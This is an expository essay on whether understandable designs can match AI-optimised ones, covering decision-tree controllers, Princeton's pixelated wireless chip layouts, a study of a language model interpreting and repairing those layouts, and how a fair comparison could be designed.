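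Heat-pump control gives an idea of how large a decision tree needs to be. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), trees with 3, 7, 15 or 31 questions learned from a neural network. Even the largest fits on one page. Some trees had a full set of questions at every level, while others grew step by step, adding questions only where they helped. With enough questions, the trees that grew step by step came closer to the network's reward. But the test covered only 14 days, which may have included little unusual weather.

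*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) proposes cutting branches from an imitation tree in stages. Comparing successive trees shows which rules disappear and whether performance changes, which gives a rough curve of performance against tree size for that controller.

Short programs can also match networks, as AlphaEvolve's one-line rule for assigning jobs did at Google. But most of this evidence comes from tasks with a few meaningful measurements, such as pole balancing, which has four inputs and two possible actions. A readable tree would be much harder to build for a robot that steers by camera, because its inputs are pixels. Success on small tasks is therefore weak evidence that people could understand a controller for a robot or a whole factory.

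### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

Wireless chips contain metal structures that filter, split or combine signals. Engineers traditionally build these structures from standard shapes. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divides the area into a grid of tiles, each filled with metal or left empty, and has a program search for a pattern that meets a specification. An 18-by-18 grid allows more than 10⁹⁰ patterns.

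Simulating each candidate would be slow, so Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues used deep learning to speed up the search (*Nature Communications*, 2024). According to *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026), a neural network predicts how a candidate shape will behave, and a search program uses those predictions to find a shape with the desired behaviour.

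Sengupta said of the AI-generated chip designs in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) also describes them as outperforming traditional chips. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which draws on an article by Sengupta, prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

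These results show that the unfamiliar designs beat existing conventional ones, but not that they would beat the best possible conventional design, because a program searched through the tile patterns while engineers designed most of the older chips by hand. Breiman's comparison of random forests with CART had a similar weakness. However, *End-to-End RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design*, from Sengupta's group, argues that non-intuitive designs can escape trade-offs that limit the known types of circuit. If so, restricting a chip to those types would limit its performance even with a better search.

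Other results suggest that the gap may be small for some parts. *Alpha-RF* (2026) presents an AI tool that designed radio filters comparable or superior to those of experienced engineers, and reports signs of "expert-like design intuitions". If an unrestricted search arrives at a solution like an expert's, a conventional filter is probably close to the best.

Nobody appears to have published a search for the most understandable design that matches one of the Princeton chips. The closest work may be a 2026 conference paper by Sengupta's group, cited in *K-TRAIL* (2026). Its title describes control over the style of an amplifier, "from classical to non-intuitive". With such control, engineers could measure how performance changes as they make the design more conventional.

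### Reading a pattern after the search

Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, tried to explain the finished patterns instead. They gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the tile patterns as text and asked it to describe each one as an ordinary circuit and predict its behaviour, without a calculator or simulator. It correctly identified how the metal was connected in all 22 layouts, including eight designs from a search program and five random patterns.

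For all eight designs searched, it found a circuit made mainly of familiar parts in sequence. It described one as a ladder of components that lowers the impedance (the resistance to an alternating signal), followed by a coil connected to ground. An odd-looking pattern may therefore do a fairly conventional job.

The explanations were only partly accurate. Zhou and Sengupta measured errors on a standard impedance chart with a radius of 1. The average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for assuming 50 ohms at every frequency. Most of the error came from the circuits the model proposed rather than its arithmetic. The model placed features at frequencies about 16% too low, and it misjudged the intended frequency of five of the eight designs.

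Repairing a design is a stricter test of the model's understanding. Zhou and Sengupta gave it seven designs that had failed their specifications and let it change up to 12 tiles, with five simulations for each design. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. It correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall for 21 of its 26 edits. But Zhou and Sengupta did not test how many designs random changes would have repaired with the same number of simulations.

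One repair is also relevant to the packing theorem, which assumes that similar models have similar losses. The language model changed two of the 324 tiles, disconnecting a metal plate from ground and joining it to the signal path, and the share of available power that the design lost fell from about 17% to 10%. Designs that differ in under 1% of their tiles can thus perform very differently, so a conventional layout that closely resembles a good pattern may still work badly. Counting the tiles that differ is probably the wrong way to measure distance, since two layouts that look nothing alike may also contain the same circuit and perform similarly.

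To look for an understandable alternative, engineers could take the circuit that the language model proposed, correct it in a simulator, build it from standard coils and lines, and compare its loss and size with those of the original pattern. As Zhou and Sengupta note, the tile grid already includes conventional layouts. The best conventional layout on that grid could therefore match the best pattern overall, but not beat it.

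### What a fair test would hold fixed

Finding an understandable design of equal performance shows that one exists for that specification, but a failed search usually doesn't show that none exists. Even a billion simulations would cover less than one part in 10⁸⁰ of the 18-by-18 patterns, and engineers might have missed a good conventional design outside the standard types. The energy models are an exception, because a solver can prove that no plan in the model meets a given limit.

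A fair comparison of restricted and unrestricted designs would need several things to be the same for both:

- the specification, the materials and the available area
- the simulator and the number of simulations, with repeated searches to average out luck
- the treatment after the search, including any tuning by experts
- the tests on manufactured copies, under conditions that the search did not use

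Engineers would also have to define the restriction before seeing any results, for example as a maximum of ten standard components. A size limit alone would not be enough, since a small design can still be hard to understand. Other engineers should therefore try to predict the effect of changing a part and to repair faulty versions, with random changes as a baseline.

Repeating the comparison with limits of 5, 10, 20 and 40 components would show how much performance the designs lose at each limit. Repeating it on larger systems would show whether that loss grows with system size, which tests on single filters or pole-balancing controllers cannot establish.

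Power grids would be a practical place to start. Planners could limit the number of sites in a model like Neumann and Brown's and measure how much the limit raises the cost of the cheapest plan. The problem would take longer to solve and would no longer be convex, because each site is either built or not. But standard solvers report a lower bound on the cost as they run, so planners who stopped the search early would still know how much cheaper, at most, another plan could be.
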